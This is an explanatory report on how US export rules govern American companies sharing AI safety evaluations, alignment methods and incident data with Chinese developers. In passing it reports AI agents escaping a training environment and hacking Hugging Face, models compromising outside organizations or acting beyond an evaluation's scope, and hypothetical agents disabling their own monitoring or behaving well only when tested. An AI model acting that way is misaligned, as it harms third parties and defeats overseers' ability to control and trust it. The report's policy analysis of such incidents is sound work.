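# What AI safety information American companies may share with Chinese firms under US export controls

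## How US export law treats information, and what counts as AI safety information

Export controls are federal rules on what people and companies may send out of the United States. They cover knowledge as well as goods such as machine tools and computer chips, so a design file, a manual or an engineer's explanation over the phone can need a government license. This matters to American AI companies because much of what they have learned about making AI systems safe is unpublished: methods for testing a model, techniques for training it to behave well, and records of what went wrong. Chinese developers could use that information to make their own models safer, if the law allows American companies to share it.

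In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". These arrangements are between governments, and companies in the two countries still have no settled legal route for exchanging safety information with each other.

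The most relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, discusses them alongside the State Department's controls on weapons and the Treasury Department's sanctions. Commerce is mainly responsible for commercial AI because it is "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Cremean also finds that the government's AI controls have dealt mostly with hardware, and that the few controls on AI software are narrow. The more recent rule in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also concerns hardware, specifically advanced chips and servers.

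How US export law treats safety information therefore depends mostly on general definitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) put many of them into the EAR in a June 2016 rule, six years before ChatGPT was released.

### How information is exported

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing a training guide to a colleague in Beijing is an export, and so is flying there with the guide on a laptop. This is true whether or not anyone pays for the guide.

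A company can also share information without sending a file. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, information is "released" when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A researcher who explains an unpublished training method on a video call has released it, and one who leaves it on a whiteboard during a site visit may have done so too. An inspection counts only if it reveals the information, and a visitor who watches a finished chatbot answer questions has probably learned nothing about how the company built it.

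BIS uses the term "access information" for passwords, decryption keys and network codes that open encrypted material. A company that shares access information, knowing that this will release the material, needs whatever authorization it would need to send the material itself. Sending or storing unclassified files abroad is not an export if the company encrypts them end to end to a federal standard, keeps the means of decryption from third parties, and does not deliberately store them in one of a group of countries that includes China. An American laboratory that meets these conditions can, for example, keep a backup on a server in Ireland without exporting it.

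Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies that are not incorporated or registered in the United States. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa opens controlled training code in a San Francisco office, the company has exported that code to China, but it would not have done so if the employee held a green card.

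BIS goes by a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat a Chinese-born researcher who has since become a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's own researchers, notes that the State Department's arms rules are stricter and count every country where the person has held citizenship. A deemed export needs a license only if sending the same information to that country would need one, and much information never needs one.

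### The order of questions

A company's lawyer takes the questions in a fixed order, because an early answer can end the matter:

1. Is the information subject to the EAR at all?
2. Does an entry on the Commerce Control List cover it?
3. Where is it going, to whom, and for what use?
4. If it needs a license, does a license exception apply?

Whether the EAR apply to information depends largely on whether it counts as "technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related activities such as installation and repair. The information can take any form, so an unpublished note on how to configure a model's training run is technology, and so is the same advice given aloud.

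In the definition of "technology", "development" includes design research and the testing of prototypes, and "production" includes testing and quality assurance. A company therefore cannot assume that a safety test falls outside the EAR just because it measures a model without improving it. Information that nobody needs in order to develop, produce or use anything is not technology, and Part 734 leaves it outside the EAR. A memo to the board reporting that an incident occurred is probably an example.

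Some technology is outside the EAR as well. The main exclusions are for published information, which the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, and for the results of fundamental research, which researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national security reasons. The second exclusion stops applying to a result once a company decides to keep it proprietary. Smaller exclusions cover university courses, patents and work on published technical standards. None of these exclusions depends on whether the information improves safety, so the same tests apply to a method for making a model more honest as to a method for making it faster.

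If information is subject to the EAR, the lawyer still has to determine whether sharing it requires a license.

**Classification.** The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of named items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit shows which of ten categories the item belongs to, and the letter shows its type, such as D for software or E for technology. For example, ECCN 4E091 is a technology entry in the computer category that concerns AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The August 2026 text of the EAR still refers to this entry, but that doesn't establish whether BIS enforces it.

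Many technology entries cover only technology that is "required" for the controlled item, so they are often narrower than they look. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical product that needs a license if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", because only they are peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level. By the same reasoning, a document can discuss a controlled AI system at length and contain little or no controlled technology.

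Anything that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own is labeled EAR99. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, the Commerce Department's guide for companies trading with China, describes EAR99 items as generally low-technology consumer goods. The label can also apply to an AI laboratory's files, even though they don't fit that description. For example, an internal guide to grading a model's refusals would be EAR99 if no ECCN covered it. Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99* places EAR99 technical data in the gray area between material with its own control category and material that anyone can get.

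For a listed item, the lawyer checks the reasons for control in the ECCN entry against BIS's country chart. EAR99 information can usually go to China without a license, unless the recipient or the use makes one necessary.

The recipient is the factor that most often changes whether a license is required. The Entity List names foreign parties that BIS has reasonable cause to connect with activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. Sending a listed party anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, generally requires a license, though some entries have a narrower scope. A laboratory that could email the grading guide to one Chinese developer without a license may need one to send it to a developer on the list.

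In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that extends Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more. BIS suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension for two more months, until January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, a listed parent does not by itself bring an unlisted subsidiary under the restrictions, but that could change within weeks. The September 2026 summit also extended the US-China trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The rule's future may well depend on the trade talks.

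How a recipient will use an item is harder to check than who the recipient is. Any item subject to the EAR needs a license if the exporter knows that it is going to a military-intelligence use or to certain uses connected with weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which BIS may infer from willful avoidance of the facts. The International Trade Administration warns that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which blurs the line between civilian firms and the armed forces, can make it hard for American companies to identify partners with military links. Finding out what a Chinese laboratory will do with a document, and who else will read it, is harder than looking up the document's ECCN.

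**Exceptions and licenses.** A license exception lets a company export without applying for a license if it meets stated conditions. License Exception ACE, for example, covers certain cybersecurity items, so a laboratory that wanted to send a controlled hacking tool to a testing partner abroad would check its conditions first. If no exception fits, the company applies for a license. According to the International Trade Administration, the general policy for China is to approve applications for civil users and civil uses, while applications involving weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence generally face a presumption of denial.

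A company in doubt can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a classification or an advisory opinion, but BIS says that neither counts as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. A company can therefore get a written answer on which ECCN applies to its training method and still have to judge for itself whether the EAR cover that method at all. This is awkward for safety information, because much of it falls near the edge of the definition of technology.

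### Three kinds of safety information

"AI safety information" here covers evaluation methods, alignment techniques and incident data. It is not a legal category, and the definitions in Part 772, as of August 2026, have no entry for artificial intelligence or for safety. A lawyer would not give one answer for all three kinds of information, as an example of each shows.

An evaluation method is a way to find out what a model can do or tends to do. A test for dangerous biology knowledge, for example, might consist of several hundred questions about growing and altering harmful microbes, an answer key, instructions for getting full answers from a model that tends to refuse, and the score above which the company treats the model as dangerous. The answer key may be the most sensitive part. Category 1 of the Commerce Control List includes microorganisms and toxins, so an unpublished answer that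 explained how to produce a listed pathogen could fall under an ECCN unrelated to AI.

Alignment techniques are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. Suppose a company finds that its model claims to have finished tasks it has abandoned, and develops a training recipe that reduces this deception. The recipe consists of example tasks, a scoring method that rewards the model for admitting failure, and the code that runs the training. This fits the definition of technology better than the biology test does. BIS treats a change to an existing item's design as creating a new item, and information for the changed design as technology for developing or producing it. A recipe for retraining a model looks very much like such information.

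Incident data are records of an AI system doing harm or coming close to it. If an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an outside company's server during a test, the incident report would probably contain a timeline, the agent's instructions, a description of the security flaw it used, the attack code it wrote, and logs with the names and addresses of the server's customers. The timeline may not count as technology under the export rules, while the attack code could be controlled software. The rules apply to each piece of information rather than to the document as a whole, so a lawyer would review each part separately before deciding what could be shared.

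The customer logs also raise a problem under the Justice Department's data security rule, which is separate from the EAR. That rule prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China, certain other countries, or people and companies linked to them access to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans or to certain government-related data. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules prohibit certain American investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and require investors to notify the government of others. These rules become relevant when cooperation on safety involves a joint venture or a stake in a Chinese partner. Complying with the EAR does not ensure compliance with either department's rules, and BIS tells exporters that they may have to comply with more than one program at once.

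## Four views of how much safety information should cross

People who worry about AI risk disagree about how much safety information should reach Chinese developers. Some think the law already allows enough sharing, because a company can publish its safety work. Others find the law too unclear and want the government to create an exception or write guidance. A third group would keep exchange narrow, and a fourth would leave it to the US and Chinese governments.

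These views overlap, and their best-known supporters mostly discuss cooperation with China in general rather than export law. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made arguments that are relevant to all four.

### Publishing is enough

The case for leaving the law alone starts with the exclusion for published information. An American company needs no license to post a new training technique on its website, where Chinese developers can read it. It doesn't have to find out who the readers are or whether they have military links, and even a developer on the Entity List can download the page. Publication also lets outside researchers check the work, which a private exchange between two companies does not.

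In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which "technical safety innovations, once published, could be adopted by other companies", and competition for staff and customers would push those companies to match good practices. He is writing about AI companies in general and doesn't claim that export law leaves enough room for exchange with China. But a company can copy a published technique without any agreement with the company that developed it, so the strategy could work even between rivals whose governments distrust each other.

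Chinese developers have good reason to read what American companies publish. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. Anthropic later reported publicly that its models had compromised three other organizations that month. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund, lists these incidents alongside one in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. Moonshot's engineers can study the public accounts of the American failures without anyone needing permission from BIS.

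Open release has also let an American company benefit from a Chinese model. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against an attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue was arguing for open models, not commenting on export controls.

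Publication reaches attackers as well as developers, so a company can't responsibly post the answer key to a test of dangerous biology knowledge or the details of a security flaw that nobody has fixed. Supporters of the present law could reply that this material shouldn't go to China anyway. That is plausible for the answer key, but less so for the security flaw if Chinese developers run the affected software.

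### Companies need clearer permission

On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels, both governmental and private, for sharing safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Publication can't provide such channels. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that competing countries have sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology".

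Altman was speaking about cooperation in general and did not ask for a change to the EAR. But the EAR would matter for a private channel, because a report that goes only to selected companies isn't available to the public and so isn't covered by the exclusion for published information.

Suppose an American company discovers that its agents can switch off a widely used monitoring tool, and knows that a Chinese company relies on the same tool. Before the American company sends a warning, its lawyer has to work through the usual questions about the information and its recipient, without a ruling from BIS on whether the EAR apply. The warning may lose most of its value during this review. The company also risks a penalty if sending the warning violates export law, but that law doesn't penalize it for staying silent.

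An exception could remove some of this doubt by allowing certain kinds of warning on stated conditions. Written guidance could be a more modest step, for example by confirming that a description of a failure without code or design details does not count as technology under the export rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and warns that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The passage is about companies in democratic countries, so it shows that at least one major developer is worried about legal obstacles, but not that export law is the obstacle.

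Some former officials argue that the United States learns from contact with China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chu was talking about dialogue with Chinese officials, and the same reasoning would support exchange between companies only if the Chinese companies sent useful information back.

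Companies that ask BIS for guidance also risk getting a stricter reading of the rules than their own, and a written answer would then rule out exchanges that some lawyers now consider lawful.

### Exchange should stay narrow

Much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A training recipe that reduces deception would help a Chinese company build a more honest model, but it would also help the company sell more subscriptions or supply an army with a reliable agent. Safety tests can also help make a model more capable, since a detailed test of hacking ability shows a developer where its model falls short. On this view, exchange should cover only a few subjects where the safety benefit clearly outweighs the help to a competitor, and the government should consider tightening the rules that let unlisted information go to China without a license.

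Supporters can point to a September 8, 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. In it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse six Chinese firms of large-scale "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another. The firms are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies recognize distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they allege that these firms broke American companies' terms of use, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and made distillation the core of their AI development.

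According to the agencies, the firms have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations", which helped them get around American companies' geographic restrictions. Some requests were for a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

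China rejected the accusation as "groundless", according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). It has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Some details in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had been public since January. These discrepancies are a reason to treat the specifics with care, though they don't refute the general accusation.

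The accusation is also only indirect evidence about safety information. The abilities that DeepSeek allegedly copied include legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, and the agencies' list for the company contains no safety tests. Distillation happens without the American company's consent, so a stricter rule on voluntary exchange wouldn't stop it. The advisory is more relevant where it lists two training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, for both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, for Moonshot. Companies use both methods to improve capability and to align models, so know-how developed for one purpose can easily serve the other.

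Another argument for narrow exchange is that the United States needs to stay ahead. According to Lim and Kok, Amodei warned in the September essay that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep pushing forward. On this reasoning, a clear American lead would make it easier to slow down for safety. Anthropic has also urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, though it was writing mainly about computing power.

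In November 2026, Amodei restated a proposal that the United States pursue safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. A person can therefore want strict limits on chips and also want Chinese developers to have better safety methods. The argument about the American lead supports limits on safety information only if that information would help China catch up by a meaningful amount.

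Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the rational US response to Chinese progress is international collaboration rather than a race. They make a general case for cooperation and don't identify which information companies should be free to send.

Punishing Chinese firms could also make safety talks harder. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over Moonshot's alleged distillation. The consultant Paul Triolo then warned that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" the planned AI dialogue, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). The United States and China still held their first talks that September, less than two weeks after the distillation advisory.

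### Governments should carry the information

Governments, unlike companies, can check intelligence about a foreign laboratory's military ties and make commitments on behalf of a country. If an American company reports a failure to an American agency, it hasn't exported anything, and the agency can decide what to tell China. Many of the company's legal questions would then become policy questions for the government.

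In his September essay, Amodei proposes, roughly, that companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another on safety standards while democratic governments deal with authoritarian ones. At the Security Council, he proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Roytburg, governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman told the same meeting that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", but he also wanted private channels, so he only partly fits this view.

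*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭 2026) reports that Russia's deputy UN representative went further and said that dialogue about AI risk must be intergovernmental. The statement concerned international AI talks as a whole and didn't address American export rules.

The two governments don't need to trust each other much to begin. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system for AI incidents requires only that both sides acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". Sun suggested naming points of contact, agreeing on how to classify incidents and setting emergency procedures, so that neither side mistakes an accident for an attack. Welch expected little from the September summit but argued that the two countries should start building channels before the risks become harder to ignore. The summit did produce an agreement on an incident channel.

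Chu makes a more hard-headed case for dialogue, which Chow quotes her describing as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She asks whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade officials in Washington who see talks as a concession, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

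Channels between the two governments have sometimes failed when they were most needed. Lim and Kok recall that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also note that the new proposal doesn't involve the private sector, which is a serious gap because companies run the models and hold most of the records. Bessent described the system as one for incidents that could threaten national security, so it might carry news of a runaway cyberattack but would be poorly suited to sharing a training method that makes models more honest.

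### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over four questions, and the first is what the EAR control. If they do not control most unpublished evaluation methods and incident reports, companies may need little more than a clear statement from BIS. If they control many of these, regular exchange would require an exception or a change in the rules.

It also matters whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. An American company could let a Chinese laboratory run safety tests on its model over the internet without sending any weights or code. This would be a convenient way to cooperate if the law allows it, but the firms in the distillation advisory allegedly used the same kind of access to extract what they wanted.

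The case for BIS guidance is strong if the rules deter companies from sharing information they could legally share, but much weaker if companies stay silent to protect trade secrets, because guidance would not change that.

The hardest question is whether safety can be separated from capability. An exception for safety information needs a boundary that companies and officials can apply, and drawing one would be difficult if the same training method makes a model both more honest and more capable. Publishing such a method would help a Chinese competitor as much as emailing it would, and the EAR generally do not restrict publication.

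## Published research and open-source code as the lawful channel

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes published information and fundamental research from the regulations, which lets a company share safety work by publishing it. The same section contains narrower exclusions, including one for "non-proprietary system descriptions". That phrase might cover a general account of how a company monitors its agents, but section 734.3 does not define it, so a careful lawyer would rely on the two broader exclusions.

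### What counts as published

Unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal regulations. The August 2026 text gives five examples: subscriptions open to anyone who wants one, public libraries, open conferences, public websites, and manuscripts that authors send out for possible publication. Other routes can count too, because the words "such as" introduce the list.

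A company does not need permission to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to exporters' questions, explains that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. This applies even to technology that would otherwise need a license for export to every country except Canada.

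A preprint, which is a paper posted before peer review, counts as published once it is on a public website, even if it is copyrighted. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the current definition of "published", one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site could be obscure and the post could be brief, but BIS kept the provision. Cremean argues that agencies have avoided substantial controls on AI software because many such controls would be ineffective, which is a practical reason to expect publication to remain a lawful channel.

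An unpublished draft is protected only when its authors intend to make it public if it is accepted and are sending it to co-authors, editors, reviewers, organizers of open conferences or researchers doing fundamental research. An American researcher can thus email an unfinished paper to a co-author in Beijing. Two companies that exchange a confidential white paper with no plan to publish it don't get this protection.

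A conference talk counts as published if the conference is open. According to BIS's answers, all technically qualified members of the public must be eligible to attend, and attendees must be free to take notes. Organizers may charge a fee that reflects their costs and may choose among applicants by scientific competence. A workshop limited to staff from five selected AI companies would probably not qualify.

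Public code repositories work the same way as public papers. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the Linux Foundation (2019), which hosts open-source software projects, stated that its projects' software was outside the EAR because the public could get it with no restrictions beyond the open-source licenses. Calling code "open source" is not enough to exclude it from the EAR. If a company makes people apply for access to a repository and turns some away, it has probably not published the code. A license that forbids users to pass the code on would also be a problem.

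Encryption code is the main exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* explains that BIS controls encryption software because it can keep information secret, not because of any ideas it conveys. Public source code for encryption is still outside the EAR, but if it uses "non-standard cryptography", the publisher must email a copy or the web address to BIS and a second government office. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* notes that many more kinds of encryption code required this email before 2021. Non-standard cryptography now means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. A laboratory that publishes code to protect a test's answer key would have to send the email if it invented its own cipher, but not if it used a standard encryption library.

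The only other exception in section 734.7 is for files that let a machine produce a firearm. Nothing in the section singles out AI.

### Readers on the Entity List

Companies on the Entity List can use published information too, because the list restricts only items subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) confirms this for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

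Organizations have still misjudged the rules. In 2019, IEEE, an American engineering association, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reports that IEEE lifted the restrictions after Chinese scientists protested and the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to its publication activities. IEEE's revised guidance (2019) allows employees of listed companies to write and review papers, speak at open conferences, and join technical email lists that are open or have a public archive. For private discussions, IEEE advises people to ask a lawyer.

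Treasury sanctions can restrict publishing even where the EAR do not. The leading AI conference NeurIPS, in its policy *Institutional Eligibility*, treats peer review and publishing as services that it cannot provide to anyone on Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced a much wider ban. Baptista reported for Reuters that the ban would have excluded researchers at any entity under US sanctions, and that the conference reversed it soon after China's largest federation for technology professionals began a boycott. NeurIPS (2026) apologized and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers.

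The reversal came after four days, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST, an influential Chinese science organization, still would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work. Open publication is lawful, but it depends on researchers in both countries wanting to use the same conferences and journals.

### What publication does not free

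Publishing a paper removes only its contents from the EAR's control, and its authors usually know more than they publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development Context* (2020) lists exchanges that need a license if they disclose technology subject to the EAR to a listed company. They include private technical meetings, emails with unpublished attachments, closed document repositories and non-public demonstrations. The EAR now have a separate exclusion for standards-related activity, so the opinion may no longer apply to exchanges within a standards body, but it is still a useful guide to what BIS considers non-public.

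Outside certain restricted areas, an American consultant may help a Chinese company apply a published method. BIS said in its 2016 rule that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from certain work on missiles and on biological or chemical weapons, and services connected with an export violation. It has since extended the restrictions on Americans' own activities to cover, among other things, support for Chinese military intelligence and for some advanced chip production. If the consultant explains an unpublished method, that explanation is a release of technology, whatever the contract calls the work.

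Controlled items need their own export authorization even when the research that uses them can be published freely. BIS gives the example of British and American universities that jointly study the Marburg virus and place no limits on publication. They can discuss their methods and results freely, but the American university needs a license to send virus samples to Britain. Similarly, publishing a safety test does not give a laboratory permission to ship restricted chips to run it on.

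### Research inside a company

Much AI safety research is done at companies that review papers before release, which makes the fundamental-research exclusion harder to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily "published and shared broadly within the research community". The researchers must also be free of proprietary or national security restrictions. A corporate laboratory can meet this definition because the bureau considers whether the researchers intend and are free to publish, not the type of institution.

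Research can go through proprietary review and remain fundamental, depending on the purpose of the review. A company may check that a paper won't compromise patent rights, if this delays publication only temporarily. A sponsor may also check that researchers haven't accidentally included proprietary information it gave them. But if the company uses the review to decide whether to keep the results as a trade secret, they are subject to the EAR while that decision is pending.

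BIS's answers include a very similar case, in which a scientist who studies lasers at a corporation's central laboratory must submit results for review and wants to discuss them with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. The scientist may need a license if the review allows the corporation to withhold the results. Once the corporation has cleared everything the scientist intends to share, and the scientist is free to publish it and intends to, the information is outside the EAR, even before the paper appears.

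For an AI company, the date of clearance therefore matters more than the date of publication. Suppose a researcher discovers a new alignment technique in March, the company clears the paper in May, and the paper appears in June. If the researcher described the technique on a call with a Chinese laboratory in April, they would disclose information still subject to the EAR. In late May, after clearance, they could discuss what the company had cleared without doing so. If the company decided in June to keep the technique secret instead, the May call would remain lawful. BIS says that a decision to restrict publication is not retroactive, though it may affect later exports.

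Companies can also share information through universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the EAR do not apply when a company gives its own unpublished information to a university research group that includes a Chinese citizen, provided the agreement lets the university publish that information freely. The *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which BIS updated in November 2025, also allow companies to do fundamental research with universities on the Entity List. They warn that input data may still be subject to the EAR, so contributing confidential incident logs to a joint project does not by itself exempt them.

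Even when sharing unpublished results with a Chinese visitor is lawful, BIS also tells university scientists to assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of potential military value.

### Does wide use publish a model?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 blog essay, suggests that section 734.7 gives Anthropic a "plausible out" because the section excludes software that has spread widely from export controls. The essay compares the section to sanctions law's exception for informational materials, and connects both to the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

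The wording of section 734.7 does not support this argument well. The test is whether the public can obtain the software and pass it on, regardless of how many people use it. A Fable subscriber receives the model's answers but not its weights or code, and so has no copy of the model to pass on. The section does mention subscriptions, but only those that give people the published information itself.

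The essay's main argument, that access to a model over the internet is not a release of its technology because users never see the weights, architecture or source code, also counts against the suggestion. If that argument is right, selling access to the public does not publish the model either. The publication argument is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download and redistribute, and the 2025 controls on model weights excluded weights published this way.

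### An evaluation suite and a request for help

Suppose an American laboratory builds a suite of tests for whether an AI agent tries to switch off its own monitoring. It posts the tasks, the grading code and a manual in a public repository and lets anyone copy them. It keeps another 50 tasks secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them. Engineers at a Chinese company download the public files, which requires no export license.

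The engineers then report that the grading code crashes on their servers. The laboratory can fix the code and post the correction in the repository, where anyone can read it. It can also privately refer the engineers to the relevant page of the manual, since this discloses nothing new. If their company is on the Entity List, the laboratory should keep a record of the exchange, because BIS treats dealings of any kind with a listed party as a red flag.

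Next, the engineers report that their model passes almost every test, and ask how to tell whether it behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. They attach their logs. Reading them is not an export, because the information is coming into the United States. But a useful reply would probably draw on the laboratory's unpublished experiments. That reply may well count as technology, so the laboratory would have to classify it and check the recipient, unless it added the advice to the public manual instead.

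Publication doesn't help if the engineers ask for the 50 secret tasks, because publishing them would make them useless as a test. The laboratory could instead offer to run the tasks on the Chinese company's model and report only a score. A score would reveal far less than the tasks, though a detailed explanation of the model's failures could again count as "technology" under the export rules.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

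Suppose the laboratory discovers a short set of prompts that makes most models, including Chinese ones, give working instructions for producing a dangerous virus. Chinese developers would need the prompts to test their fixes, but posting the prompts would make them available to everyone. Sending them only to AI developers would not count as publication.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also says in its answers that when a researcher leaves a method or result out of a paper because of security concerns, the omitted part becomes subject to the EAR and the rest stays outside. Its guidance on biological research likewise treats university work on anthrax as outside the exclusion if its publication is restricted. The laboratory could publish a general description of the weakness and a training method that corrects it. Before sending the prompts to China, however, it would have to determine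 their export classification, and they might fall under a biological entry on the Commerce Control List.

A delay before publication might solve part of the problem. A laboratory could warn affected developers privately and publish the finding in full after 90 days, much as security researchers do with software flaws. It could argue that the finding is already "intended to be published" when it sends the warning, and in 2016 BIS dropped a proposed condition requiring publication without delay. But BIS might treat the 90-day wait as a restriction for security reasons, in which case the exclusion would apply only after the wait ended, too late to cover the private warning. The laboratory also couldn't make this argument for the virus prompts, which it should never publish.

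## Unpublished evaluation methods and alignment techniques

A company's lawyer has to classify an unpublished safety method before anyone sends it to China. A general way of testing or training a model probably matches no ECCN, which makes it EAR99 at most. The company can then usually send it to an unlisted Chinese developer without a license, unless the method contains dangerous technical data, the recipient is restricted, or the sender knows of certain military or weapons uses.

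### Why a general method may match no entry

Information counts as technology only if it is "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item. For an alignment recipe, that item is the retrained model, and for an evaluation it is the model being tested.

Lawyers could disagree about what counts as "necessary". Developers can build a working model without any particular honesty test, so one lawyer might argue that the test isn't necessary for development. Another might argue that it was necessary for the version the developer released, because the test results led to changes in that version. The older definition, which BIS quoted in a 2014 letter, began with "Specific information necessary", while the August 2026 text begins with "Information necessary". The removal of "specific" makes it harder to argue that general advice falls outside the definition.

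Even if the method is technology, an ECCN covers it only if it is "required" for a listed item's controlled features. BIS confirmed in its 2014 letter, *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations*, that this condition applies to every ECCN that controls technology, including entries that don't use the word "required". The lawyer therefore has to look for a listed item that the method helps someone make or use.

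Until recently, the most obvious export control entry to consider for these methods was ECCN 4E091, which covered AI model weights. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, then said that May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. Without that entry, a general method for training or testing a model is hard to connect to any listed item.

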